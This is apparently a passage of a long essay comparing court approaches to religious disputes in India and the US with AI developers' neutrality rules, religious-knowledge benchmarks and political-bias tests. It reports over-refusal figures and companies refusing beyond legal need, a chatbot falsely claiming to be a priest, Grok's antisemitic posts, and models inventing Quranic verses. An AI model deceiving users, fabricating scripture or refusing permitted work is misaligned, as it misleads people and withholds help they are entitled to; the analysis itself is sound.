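Justice Indu Malhotra, the only woman on the bench, dissented. She thought the religious community should decide which of its practices are essential, and that judges should not ask whether a practice is rational unless it is a social evil, such as the burning of widows. The people who brought the case were not devotees, and she did not think outsiders should be able to challenge a form of worship that had done them no harm.

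An advantage of Malhotra's view is that nobody has to prove to a court that Ayyappa objects to the women's entry. But members of a religious community disagree, and the priests and managers who speak for it are often the people whose rules are in dispute. In January 2019 two Hindu women of the excluded age entered Sabarimala under police protection, and the chief priest closed the temple to purify it. Malhotra's exception for social evils also leaves the final decision in the worst cases to judges, although they would be judging harm rather than doctrine.

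In November 2019 the Court left petitions to review the ruling undecided and referred seven broader questions to a larger bench. They include how far judges may review a religious practice, how a denomination's rights relate to equality, and whether an outsider may challenge a practice in court. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case* reported on 25 November 2026 that nine judges had heard the case for 16 days and reserved judgment on 14 May. Justice B. V. Nagarathna, one of the nine, has hinted that they may rule before the Court's Christmas break begins on 18 December. They had not ruled by early December.

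The nine judges may not agree. Hindustan Times' *Justice Nagarathna first judge to start writing Sabarimala reference verdict* (2026) noted in October that the other judges are free to write separate opinions. Like the Bodh Gaya dispute, a challenge to Muslim inheritance rules that give women smaller shares than men may have to wait for the outcome, according to Hindustan Times' *Muslim inheritance challenge may hinge on Sabarimala verdict* (2026).

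### The American refusal

American judges try not to decide doctrine at all. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), prosecutors accused the leaders of the "I Am" movement of fraud for raising money with claims that they could heal the sick by supernatural power. The Supreme Court held that a jury could consider whether the leaders sincerely believed these claims, but not whether the claims were true. Justice William Douglas wrote that people "may believe what they cannot prove". In dissent, Justice Robert Jackson doubted that jurors could separate the two questions, because they would find it hard to believe that anyone sincerely holds a view they think absurd.

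*Thomas v. Review Board* (1981) extended the refusal to disagreements within a faith. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness in Indiana, quit when his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. The state denied him unemployment benefits, and its courts noted that another Witness at the factory had no objection to the work. The Supreme Court ruled for Thomas, holding that his right did not depend on whether other Witnesses agreed with him and that judges are "not arbiters of scriptural interpretation". He might well have lost in India, where his colleague's opinion would have been good evidence that the objection was not essential to the faith.

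The American approach avoids the worst problems in the Indian cases. No American judge has to decide whether a goat is as acceptable a sacrifice as a cow, and a believer with unusual views has the same standing in court as a bishop. But judges who cannot rank religious practices also cannot give the most important ones extra protection. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), two members of the Native American Church had been fired and denied unemployment benefits for taking peyote, an illegal drug, in a religious ceremony. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that judges should not weigh how central a practice is to a faith, and the Court held that the First Amendment does not normally excuse believers from general laws. Congress and many states have since passed laws that restore some protection.

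The American approach also does little for people who have a dispute with their own religion. A woman refused ordination cannot ask a judge to rule that her church has misread Saint Paul, and in 2012 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that employment discrimination law does not govern a church's choice of ministers. The Indian test at least gives reformers a hearing, though they have to argue about the true nature of their religion.

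### How well assistants know religious law

An AI assistant can't follow the American judges completely. If a user asks what Islam teaches about interest on loans, an assistant that declines to interpret doctrine doesn't answer the question. The assistant can report a teaching without judging whether it is true, but it still has to describe the teaching accurately and choose whose version to report.

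Most of the research on this concerns Islam. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 Arabic multiple-choice questions about the Quran, *hadith* (reports of what Muhammad said and did) and Islamic law. Average accuracy ran from 39.8% for the old GPT-3.5 to 93.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the ten best models scored lower on law than on the Quran.

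Models do much worse when they have to produce an answer than when they only have to recognise one. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions from 38 legal texts, covering four Sunni and three Shia schools of law. The best model, GPT-5, answered 67.65% correctly. Some questions contained a false premise. One asked for the eight conditions that the jurist Abu Hanifa set for a contract of advance purchase. He set six, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of such premises.

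Elmahjub and colleagues also report a "hallucination" rate of 21.25% for GPT-5, but they count every wrong answer as a hallucination, so the figure does not mean that the model invented sources a fifth of the time. Another AI model graded the answers, and two experts in Islamic law who checked 140 of them mostly agreed with its grades. Newer models would probably do better.

*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) cites an earlier study in which some models, mostly open-source ones, made up Quranic verses to justify their answers about inheritance. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that missing or incomplete citations were more common than fabrication. These omissions are less alarming, but they prevent a user from checking whether a ruling comes from the Quran, a medieval jurist or a website.

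### Whose Islam, whose Christianity

Sunni Muslims recognise four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and regard all four as valid. To see which school a model treats as standard, Abdelaal and colleagues included 800 questions in their test where each of the four options was the correct ruling of a different school. Gemini 3 Flash chose the four about equally often. GPT-5.1 picked the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and Arabic-language models leaned somewhat towards the Hanafi school.

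After a correction for testing 26 models at once, only Claude Opus 4.5's lean remained statistically significant. This is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.1 figure, because 35.6% of 800 answers would be far more than chance could explain. Perhaps some models gave fewer usable answers. The results are better evidence that models differ from one another than of any particular model's lean. The test also forces a choice of one letter, while the same assistant might describe all four schools to a user who asks in ordinary words.

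Even a small lean toward one school can matter, because most Indian Muslims are Hanafi, while those in Kerala mostly follow the Shafi'i school. A model's accuracy may also vary by school. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested models on rulings from the four schools, and GPT-4o got 56% of Hanafi questions right in English but only 37% of Maliki ones. All the models did worse in Arabic, the language of most of the sources.

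Christianity raises the same problem. Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) wrote 555 moral dilemmas for *FaithfulBench* and scored how well five recent models' advice fitted the user's faith, using the Catechism as the standard for Catholics. They first tried to score all Protestants against a single guide. Even when given the guide, the models averaged +0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas and +0.32 on Methodist ones, on a scale from −1 to +1, so the score largely measured which denomination the guide resembled. They then compared seven Protestant traditions' answers to 50 everyday questions. The practical advice was the same on 78% of them and differed in substance on 16%, so they kept only questions on which the traditions agreed.

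That is a sensible way to build a test, but it resembles the essential practices test because it treats what a religion's branches share as the religion. For a Mennonite who refuses military service, this account of Christianity would leave out the belief that makes her a Mennonite. FaithfulBench covers eight traditions, one of them secular, but not Hinduism, for which choosing a standard text would be even harder.

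### Religious chatbots

Some developers have built assistants for a single faith. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most Islamic chatbots follow Sunni thought, while one called WisQu is explicitly Shia. It adds that these chatbots offer guidance resembling a fatwa, a scholar's legal opinion, outside the institutions that normally issue one.

*Ansari* (2026) describes a Sunni assistant that Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues built, which has handled more than 140,000 conversations since June 2023. Before answering, it searches the Quran, hadith collections, an encyclopaedia of Islamic law and a work of commentary. Under its published instructions, it may not quote hadith it has not retrieved, and it must present the main positions without declaring one legitimate position definitively correct. Even so, its answers to the IslamicMMLU questions leaned towards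 the Shafi'i school.

A specialist chatbot is not always a better guide to a religion than a general one. Ansari, an Islamic chatbot that looks things up, came first on the IslamicMMLU leaderboard with 94.2%, but Gemini 3 Flash beat it on law by 89.1% to 87.2%. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) also rated ChatGPT a little above Ansari for accuracy on Islamic law, 3.70 to 3.55. Looking things up helps with some errors more than others. On IslamicLegalBench, Ansari was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 but challenged 96.1% of false premises, against GPT-5's 82.4%. The main advantage of a specialist chatbot is that users can read its instructions and see which tradition it claims to represent.

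Other religious chatbots have claimed much more authority. In 2023 the news site Rest of World tested several that answered in the voice of the Hindu god Krishna, and three of them said that killing was acceptable if it was one's duty. Those answers presumably came from the Bhagavad Gita, in which Krishna urges a warrior to fight, but Hindus have argued for centuries about what that passage permits. In 2024 the American group Catholic Answers launched "Father Justin", a chatbot that told users it was a real priest, and dropped the title "Father" within days.

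### One ruling, many views or a referral

An assistant asked about a religious teaching can state one ruling, describe the range of views within the tradition, or refer the user to someone with authority in it. The best choice depends on how the tradition settles disagreements.

| Answer | A Muslim: "Does touching my wife undo my ablution?" | A Catholic: "May I agree to euthanasia for my father?" | A Hindu: "Does my religion forbid beef?" |
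|---|---|---|---|
| One ruling | "Yes" is right for a Shafi'i and wrong for a Hanafi | "No" is the Church's official teaching | "Yes" fits most Hindus but ignores communities that eat it |
| Range of views | Gives each school's rule | Can make a settled teaching look optional | Explains who observes the ban and why |
| Referral | A local scholar can answer for the user's school | A priest can help, but the teaching is already clear | Nobody has authority over all Hindus |

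*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) offers some evidence on this from Christianity. Chao gave 14 models 120 scenarios, first without special instructions and then with three sets of guidance. A general set told the models to be careful with sources and to refer people to human help when they needed it. Another also asked them to compare Christian views. On questions that divide churches, such as baptism, the models scored 88.7 out of 100 without guidance, 90.9 when they compared views and 91.4 with the general guidance. On core doctrines such as the Trinity, comparing views barely raised the score, from 84.5 without guidance to 84.8. Models asked to compare views also made more claims about sources that did not exist.

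The general guidance had its largest effect on referrals. Scores for sending people to a pastor, doctor, lawyer or emergency service when they needed one rose from 85.9 to 96.7. Some of this is unsurprising, since the guidance told the models to do what the graders rewarded. The graders were also AI models. Chao's scheme is Protestant, so it treats the sacraments as matters on which faithful Christians may differ, which a Catholic would dispute. The comparison still suggests that surveying opinions is a poor default for someone who asks what their church officially teaches or who is in danger at home.

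The assistant can often find out which ruling is relevant by asking. Kadous and colleagues found in FaithfulBench that one line identifying the user as a practising believer raised the average score for Catholic and Sunni dilemmas from −0.03 to +0.40. A one-page guide to the tradition raised it to +0.71. Without the line identifying the user as a believer, models tended to present obligations as options. One model correctly told a Muslim employee that Friday prayer is a congregational duty, then added that only he could decide whether to skip it for a meeting.

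The scoring goes too far in one respect. In one dilemma, a Catholic whose father was dying asked whether to agree to an assisted death. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra explained that the Church forbids it and described the alternatives. The user then asked it to set the faith aside and give a sensible secular view. Terra did so, and its score fell from +1 to −1, even though the user had asked a different question. An assistant that kept answering as a Catholic would be enforcing the Church's teaching on someone who had asked for a secular view. As in Thomas's case, the believer should decide what part the faith plays in the choice. But the assistant must not change its account of what the Church teaches because the user would prefer another answer.

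When the user names a school or church that has a ruling, an assistant should usually give that one ruling and say whose it is. Where recognised authorities disagree and the user hasn't chosen among them, it should describe the main positions and who holds them. A referral is most useful alongside an answer, when someone is at risk or when a scholar would need to know more about the person's life. A referral alone sends people back to the nearest authority, which may be the one they have a dispute with.

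It is easy to overlook reformers in all three. If someone in Shah Bano's position asks whether Islam obliges her former husband to support her, an assistant takes a side if it reports only the Personal Law Board's view or presents Chandrachud's reading as the plain meaning of the Quran. It can instead tell her that many traditional jurists limit the duty to the waiting period after divorce, that other Muslims read the same verses more generously, and that an Indian court can order her former husband to pay regardless of which reading is right.

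## What AI companies tell their assistants to do

When a woman in Shah Bano's position asks an assistant about Islam, the answer depends partly on rules the developer has written. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the fullest rules. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the rules for its assistant, Claude, a constitution. Both companies use these documents in training, but a model can still break the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

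### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and the eighth edition on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't address. The new edition groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared it with the old edition and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

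Each rule in the Spec has one of five levels of authority, which a Japanese news site explains in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026):

- **Root:** nobody can override the rule in a conversation.
- **System:** OpenAI sets the rule, for example according to the user's age, and nobody else can change it.
- **Developer:** a business that builds a product on the model can change the rule.
- **User:** the user can lift the rule by explicitly saying so.
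- **Guideline:** the rule gives way whenever the context makes clear that it should.

OpenAI (2025) set out its neutrality rules in the 27 October 2025 edition of its Model Spec and gave most of them User-level authority. On factual questions, the assistant was to follow the best evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it was generally to describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it was to state clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong.

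OpenAI also expected the assistant to argue for almost any side on request. Its examples include arguments that buildings should be limited to three storeys and that Stalin was a good leader. The sample answer on Stalin begins with a note that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths, while the one on buildings has no warning. If a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, the assistant tosses an imaginary coin in OpenAI's sample answer.

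Another rule, headed "No topic is off limits", barred the assistant from avoiding a subject solely because it was sensitive. OpenAI reasoned that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", which resembles the main objection to abstention. But this rule was only a Guideline, so a bank could still deploy an assistant limited to mortgages.

Under these rules, the assistant helps with tasks even-handedly but abstains from verdicts. The exception for slavery is closer to principled distance, because one rule about human rights leads the assistant to treat the two sides unequally. India's constitution has a similar exception in Article 17, which abolishes untouchability.

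An assistant that followed the exception would presumably condemn untouchability too. It is less clear how it should answer someone who asks whether a temple may exclude women of menstruating age. Bhargava thinks this violates the women's religious rights, while Justice Malhotra thought the religious community should decide. Somebody at OpenAI has to judge whether the question is open, and the examples of genocide and slavery give little guidance here. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 edition have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases.

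OpenAI explained in the 2025 edition that its assistant withholds verdicts because "the goal of an AI assistant is to assist humanity, not to shape it". It accepted that the assistant would therefore stay neutral on some things that many people find morally wrong. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly argues that if a model's obedience depended on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI already adjudicates some moral questions, since it decided that slavery is settled and euthanasia is not, so its argument is better understood as a reason to keep the list of settled questions short.

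### Balance in proportion to acceptance

OpenAI's idea of balance is proportional attention rather than equidistance. The 2025 edition asked for the strongest arguments for each position, but with attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". In the notation, engagement is e_i = f(x_i), where x_i measures how many people accept a view and how good the evidence for it is.

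Evidence is a good reason to give one side of a factual dispute more space. Wide acceptance of a view is harder to defend as a reason on a question of faith, partly because it depends on which population the assistant counts. Suppose a user in Chennai asks what happens after death, and the assistant divides a 500-word answer in proportion to each religion's number of followers. By India's 2011 census, Hindu views would get about 400 words and Christian views about 12. By the Pew Research Center's 2020 estimates for the world, they would get about 75 and 144.

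An assistant probably won't count words this way, but it still needs some idea of which views are significant. A model that learned mostly from English text may get that idea from countries where few Hindus live. The 2025 edition included a partial remedy, an instruction to give proper context and respect when presenting "less mainstream" religious and cultural traditions. One example was about the *jirga*, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explained why communities value jirgas and added that critics find some of their rulings contrary to human rights standards. In OpenAI's example of a violation, the assistant said that modern courts should probably replace jirgas.

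The worry about popularity already appears in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion of the Spec's first edition. One reader there called OpenAI's approach "well-intentioned but crude" and wanted the assistant to separate factual claims from value judgements instead of just presenting both sides.

The 2025 edition treated factual and moral questions differently, but its sample answer on whether to tax the wealthy more shows that the reader was partly right. The answer reports opponents' view that higher taxes could discourage investment but doesn't address whether they do, which is partly an empirical question. A user would learn more from hearing what economists have found about investment, and then the disagreement about fairness.

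### Guessing a user's faith

The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec keeps objectivity as one of the stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model may argue from one point of view when a user or developer openly asks it to, but should not adopt one because it guesses the user would welcome it. Under the same edition, the model should make more use of earlier conversations and stored memories. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026) notes that OpenAI wants the model's assumptions to be visible and easy to change, so that personalisation does not quietly steer people's choices.

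These two instructions can conflict when the user is religious. Suppose a woman mentioned last month that she goes to Mass, and now asks whether IVF is wrong. She did not ask for a Catholic answer, so the model should not simply give her one. But FaithfulBench found that models' advice fit a faith much better when one line identified the user as a practising believer, and a model that ignores her remark may give her less useful advice.

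When a request conflicts with a goal the user set earlier, the best solution may be to ask her about it. In an OpenAI example described by 日本時事新聞, a user who once asked for help resisting impulsive orders of sweets now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order without comment and flatly refusing as violations. The approved response is to ask whether this is a deliberate exception. An assistant could do the same for a Muslim who asked for help keeping the Ramadan fast and now wants lunch delivered. She may be ill or travelling, and Islamic law allows her to break the fast in either case.

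### When a business changes the default

Many people use these models through another company's product. The 2025 Spec gave the companies that build these products a lot of freedom. In one of its examples, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the approved answer begins "No". So a Catholic publisher could build an assistant that gives Catholic verdicts, and a secular charity could build one that gives the opposite.

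OpenAI wanted stricter rules for ChatGPT itself, so that customisation by third parties would not introduce biases or omissions that make it harder for users to form informed opinions.

Ambedkar defended a similar arrangement for schools in 1948, in which state schools would teach no faith as true but a community's schools could. Stray, Yang and colleagues make an argument in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) that would support such an arrangement for AI. They accept that there are good reasons to build some AI for advocacy, but consider it an essential public good to have a number of models that people on every side trust.

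Ambedkar's plan also required a community school that took state aid to get parents' consent before teaching its faith to other communities' children. The Spec had no such safeguard. OpenAI acknowledged that the user in the affirmative action example might not know that a developer had changed the default. Its usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception, but the example did not require the developer to disclose the change. Someone who opens an app called "Ask a Priest" can guess where its answers come from, but a patient who asks a hospital's assistant about contraception may not realise that the hospital is Catholic and has told the assistant what to say.

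### Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. Anthropic says it uses the text at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to write training data. It publishes the text partly so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the gap.

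But the two companies ask for nearly the same behaviour on contested questions. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer political opinions. In the constitution, it also asks Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

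| Question | OpenAI (Model Spec, October 2025 wording) | Anthropic (constitution, January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| May the assistant discuss the topic? | Yes, and sensitivity alone is no reason to refuse | Yes, with balanced information |
| Must it argue any side on request? | Generally yes | It makes the best case for most viewpoints |
| May it give a verdict? | Generally not on moral questions | It generally does not volunteer one on politics |
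| What is settled? | Well-supported facts, and the wrongness of fundamental rights violations such as slavery | Matters of empirical or moral consensus |
| May a business change the default? | Yes in its own product, with tighter limits in ChatGPT | Generally yes, within the constitution's other limits |

Anthropic wants Claude to be reticent about its political opinions because most professionals who deal with the public are. A doctor who tells every patient how to vote will lose the trust of some, who may then ignore her advice about their blood pressure. The comparison also suggests that if a user asks Claude directly what it thinks of abortion law, it should politely decline to say but explain what the law allows, as most doctors would.

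The comparison with professionals works less well for religion, because people sometimes choose a professional because of that professional's faith. A Muslim who consults an imam wants a Muslim's judgement. By default, Claude acts more like a doctor than an imam, but it can approximate a Muslim's judgement when a business or a user sets that up.

Anthropic gives similar instructions in Claude's system prompt, a text that the model receives at the start of every conversation. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic told Claude in the November 2025 version to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, to use neutral terms, and to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test". Claude passes this test if it describes a position so well that the position's supporters would think one of them had written the description. This is harder than giving both sides equal space, because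 an assistant can give a view three paragraphs and still describe it in its opponents' terms. For example, Claude's account of fasting to death would fail the test if a Jain did not recognise her own reasons in it.

The two companies' instructions may differ on persuasion. OpenAI's 2025 Spec allowed most persuasion on request. For example, if a user wrote that taxes were bad and invited the assistant to change their mind, OpenAI wanted it to try. Anthropic's instruction that Claude refrain from persuasive rhetoric sounds stricter, though Anthropic may have meant only persuasion that nobody asked for.

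MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of a conservative American group, asked Claude about free speech and complained about the answer. Claude correctly replied that the First Amendment restrains the government and not private companies. MRC objects that Claude then explained why holding private companies to the same standard would be a problem. If Claude presented this as its own conclusion, it gave an unrequested verdict on a value question, and the complaint is fair. But MRC also thinks an American company should adopt "the American free speech ethic", and an assistant that did so would be favouring one country's values. This is a single exchange reported by an opponent, so it is weak evidence of how Claude usually answers.

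Stray and colleagues object more broadly that the companies' own bias tests cover only the American division between liberals and conservatives. Anthropic's phrase "across the political spectrum" has a similar limitation, because Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Sikhs can't be placed along a single line. An assistant could, for example, satisfy both American parties and still describe Sikhism as a branch of Hinduism.

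### Google, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have published less. Google has said in its overview of the Gemini app that on subjective topics, Gemini should present several perspectives unless the user asks for a particular one. OpenAI's default is the same, but the election restrictions that Google introduced after the Modi affair also require Gemini to abstain on one kind of political question.

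When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to understand and articulate both sides of contentious issues and to refuse fewer political questions. Anyone could download and retrain the models, so a business could change any default.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, has published system prompts for its assistant, Grok. In July 2025 one version told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok soon posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler, and xAI removed the line. Later instructions let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and look for a non-partisan view instead. On this point xAI gave the user less control than OpenAI did, since OpenAI would have let the user choose the side.

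xAI's removed line shows a weakness of treating neutrality as boldness. An instruction to state unpopular truths helps on factual questions that people avoid out of embarrassment. It gives no guidance on whether a Hindu or a Christian is right about the soul, because no amount of evidence will substantiate either claim to the other's satisfaction.

### Who helps to write the rules

Amending India's constitution requires large majorities in Parliament, and judges can still strike an amendment down. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic does not specify who must approve changes to its document, though he also thinks it is much too early to make the text hard to amend. OpenAI at least publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can see when a rule has moved from one level of authority to another, but neither company's practice gives users a vote.

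Both companies have started to consult religious leaders. *Should our artificial intelligence models believe in God?*, an opinion piece in The Star by the Malaysian technology executive Edmund Yong, recounts that Anthropic discussed the "spiritual development" of Claude's constitution with religious thinkers in March 2026. Critics complained that the participants were all Christian, and the organisers later invited others. In May, a round table with OpenAI included Muslim, Hindu, Sikh, Jewish and Mormon leaders, and more meetings were planned for Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi.

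The March meeting came two months after Anthropic published the constitution, so it could have influenced only later versions. Its organisers faced the same difficulty as those of the degree ceremony at Dhaka University, who also had to decide which traditions to include. Religious leaders are also a poor source of information about disagreements within their traditions. For example, a Hindu delegate's explanation of why a temple excludes some women may differ from the women's own.

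Yong doubts that companies should encode religious rules at all, because an assistant that invokes God will have to answer "Which God?" This is a strong objection to an assistant that speaks as a believer by default, but a weaker one to an assistant that explains, on request, what a named religion teaches.

### What the US government asks

President Donald Trump signed an order on "woke AI" in July 2025 that allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order does not directly govern what companies offer the public.

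Under the second principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. An agency's assistant may therefore argue for a side when a user asks it to, as OpenAI and Anthropic both allow. The order is stricter than the 2025 Spec about hidden instructions. A contractor that secretly told its assistant to oppose affirmative action would risk breaking the order, even though an example in the Spec permitted this.

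The order names only one ideology, which conservatives dislike, though the words "such as" extend the rule to others. Article 25(2)(b) of India's constitution has a similar defect because it singles out Hindu institutions. Swapping the parties is a useful test here too. An official who would reject a model for promoting DEI should also reject one for promoting Christian nationalism. If officials reject only models that promote DEI, the order favours one side.

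The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance relies mainly on disclosure. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and they must give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. Officials therefore don't have to decide what a neutral answer about abortion looks like, but a vendor with good paperwork can comply even if its assistant is mediocre. Stray and colleagues note that AI companies have responded to the order by tuning their models against various neutrality tests.

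The order's examples concern race and sex, and it has no separate rule for religion. One of its complaints is that a model refused to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Spec of October 2025 includes a question about almost the same scenario, and the approved answer is that misgendering one person would be acceptable.

### What India asks

India's information technology ministry published voluntary guidelines on AI governance in November 2025. They set out seven broad principles, including fairness and equity, and recommend relying on existing laws for now instead of passing a separate AI act. They do not specify whether a chatbot may compare two religions or joke about a god.

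The earlier advisory that followed the Gemini episode was a little more specific. Its revised version of March 2024 still told platforms to ensure their AI models did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. It did not define bias, so a developer could satisfy one reading by discussing every party leader and another by discussing none.

The legal limits on religious content come mostly from general law. India's criminal code punishes deliberate and malicious insults to a community's religious beliefs with up to three years in prison, and it separately punishes promoting enmity between religious groups. The internet rules require platforms to make reasonable efforts to stop users from sharing material that promotes such enmity with intent to incite violence. Amendments in February 2026 required labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and shortened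 the deadline for removing unlawful content to three hours after an official order.

These provisions protect every religion, so as written they are equidistant. It is unclear how they apply to an assistant's own words. The offence of insult requires malicious intent, which is hard to attribute to a language model. The lawyer Nikhil Narendran raised a similar doubt about the internet rules after the Gemini episode. A prosecutor might have a better case against a user who asked for an insulting poem and then posted it.

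Even so, a company that fears prosecution has a good reason to refuse more than the law requires. Answering a historian's question about a Mughal emperor's conquests could offend somebody, and so could writing an essay for a Dalit user that attacks the *Manusmriti*, a Hindu text that ranks people by caste. Ambedkar publicly burned a copy in 1927. An assistant that refused to help write the essay would be protecting the text from its critics, and its refusal would be selective if it agreed to write one defending the text.

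## How even-handedness is measured

A single refusal to write an essay against the *Manusmriti* doesn't show whether an assistant is protecting Hinduism in particular or refuses to attack any scripture. The complaints about Gemini and ChatGPT were somewhat persuasive because users had made the same request about several leaders or several gods. Researchers and AI companies now make such comparisons with hundreds or thousands of requests. Some tests compare an assistant's answers to paired requests, some ask people whether an answer is slanted, and others count how many of the public's views an answer represents. An assistant can do well on one test and badly on another, especially if it refuses often.

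### Paired requests

In a paired test, two requests differ only in the side they name. A tester might ask for an essay defending a Republican healthcare policy and then one defending a Democratic policy, or for a mosque talk on charity and then a temple talk on the same subject. If one essay is three detailed paragraphs and the other is a few bullet points, the assistant has favoured a side, even if both are accurate.

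Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 political topics. The tasks include essays, stories, jokes and requests to weigh evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both requests got help of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** how often an answer acknowledged the other side, for example with a "however".
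- **Refusals:** how often the model declined to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic considers the top four about equal. Llama also refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus, 3% for Sonnet and near zero for Grok.

Anthropic's definition of even-handedness requires helpful answers to both requests in a pair, so refusing both should fail on that measure, even though it treats them alike, and should also count as a refusal. Vague answers are harder to grade. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check on Claude's grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people saw it differently, while Claude failed such pairs. The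 graders differed most on Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on which model did the grading.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual even-handedness grades, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The models grade consistently with each other, but they could be making the same mistakes. Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that tells it to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. This may have helped Claude's score relative to GPT-5's, though Gemini scored highest without one.

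A high score for opposing perspectives isn't always good. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers, more than any other model, but a Catholic who asks for a homily against abortion may not want the case for abortion rights in it. The average can also conceal a bias. A model that added caveats to 92% of its essays supporting one party and to none of its essays supporting the other would also score 46%. The even-handedness grade should reveal a gap that large, but it might miss a smaller one.

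Anthropic published new scores on the test with its *election safeguards update* in April 2026. They were 95% and 96%, about the same as the year before, so the test may no longer distinguish well between good models. The safety reports on later models give less precise findings. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. In July it rated Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on a broader set of safety tests that includes bias, and in September it reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

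OpenAI's test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), varies the user's tone as well as their political side. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic, ranging from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the assistant's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. An unjustified refusal therefore counts as bias even if the assistant refuses everyone.

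Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any earlier OpenAI model, with a reduction of about 30%. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and spreadsheets, so this figure is weak evidence of how it handles questions about abortion.

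Whoever writes a paired test decides which questions have two legitimate sides. *POW* (2025) mapped the political positions that models would argue for. Most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right, or for views that combined right-wing economics with social liberalism. They would, however, argue for positions further to the liberal left than their defaults. The refusals on right-wing economics look like selective abstention. The refusals on authoritarianism might follow from a common rule about human rights, as OpenAI's exception for slavery does. A paired test penalises both equally because it measures equidistance. Someone who prefers principled distance would have to decide which failures were justified.

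### Ratings of slant

A slant test measures how politically slanted people find an answer. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), had Americans judge whether models' answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. A score of zero means readers saw no lean overall.

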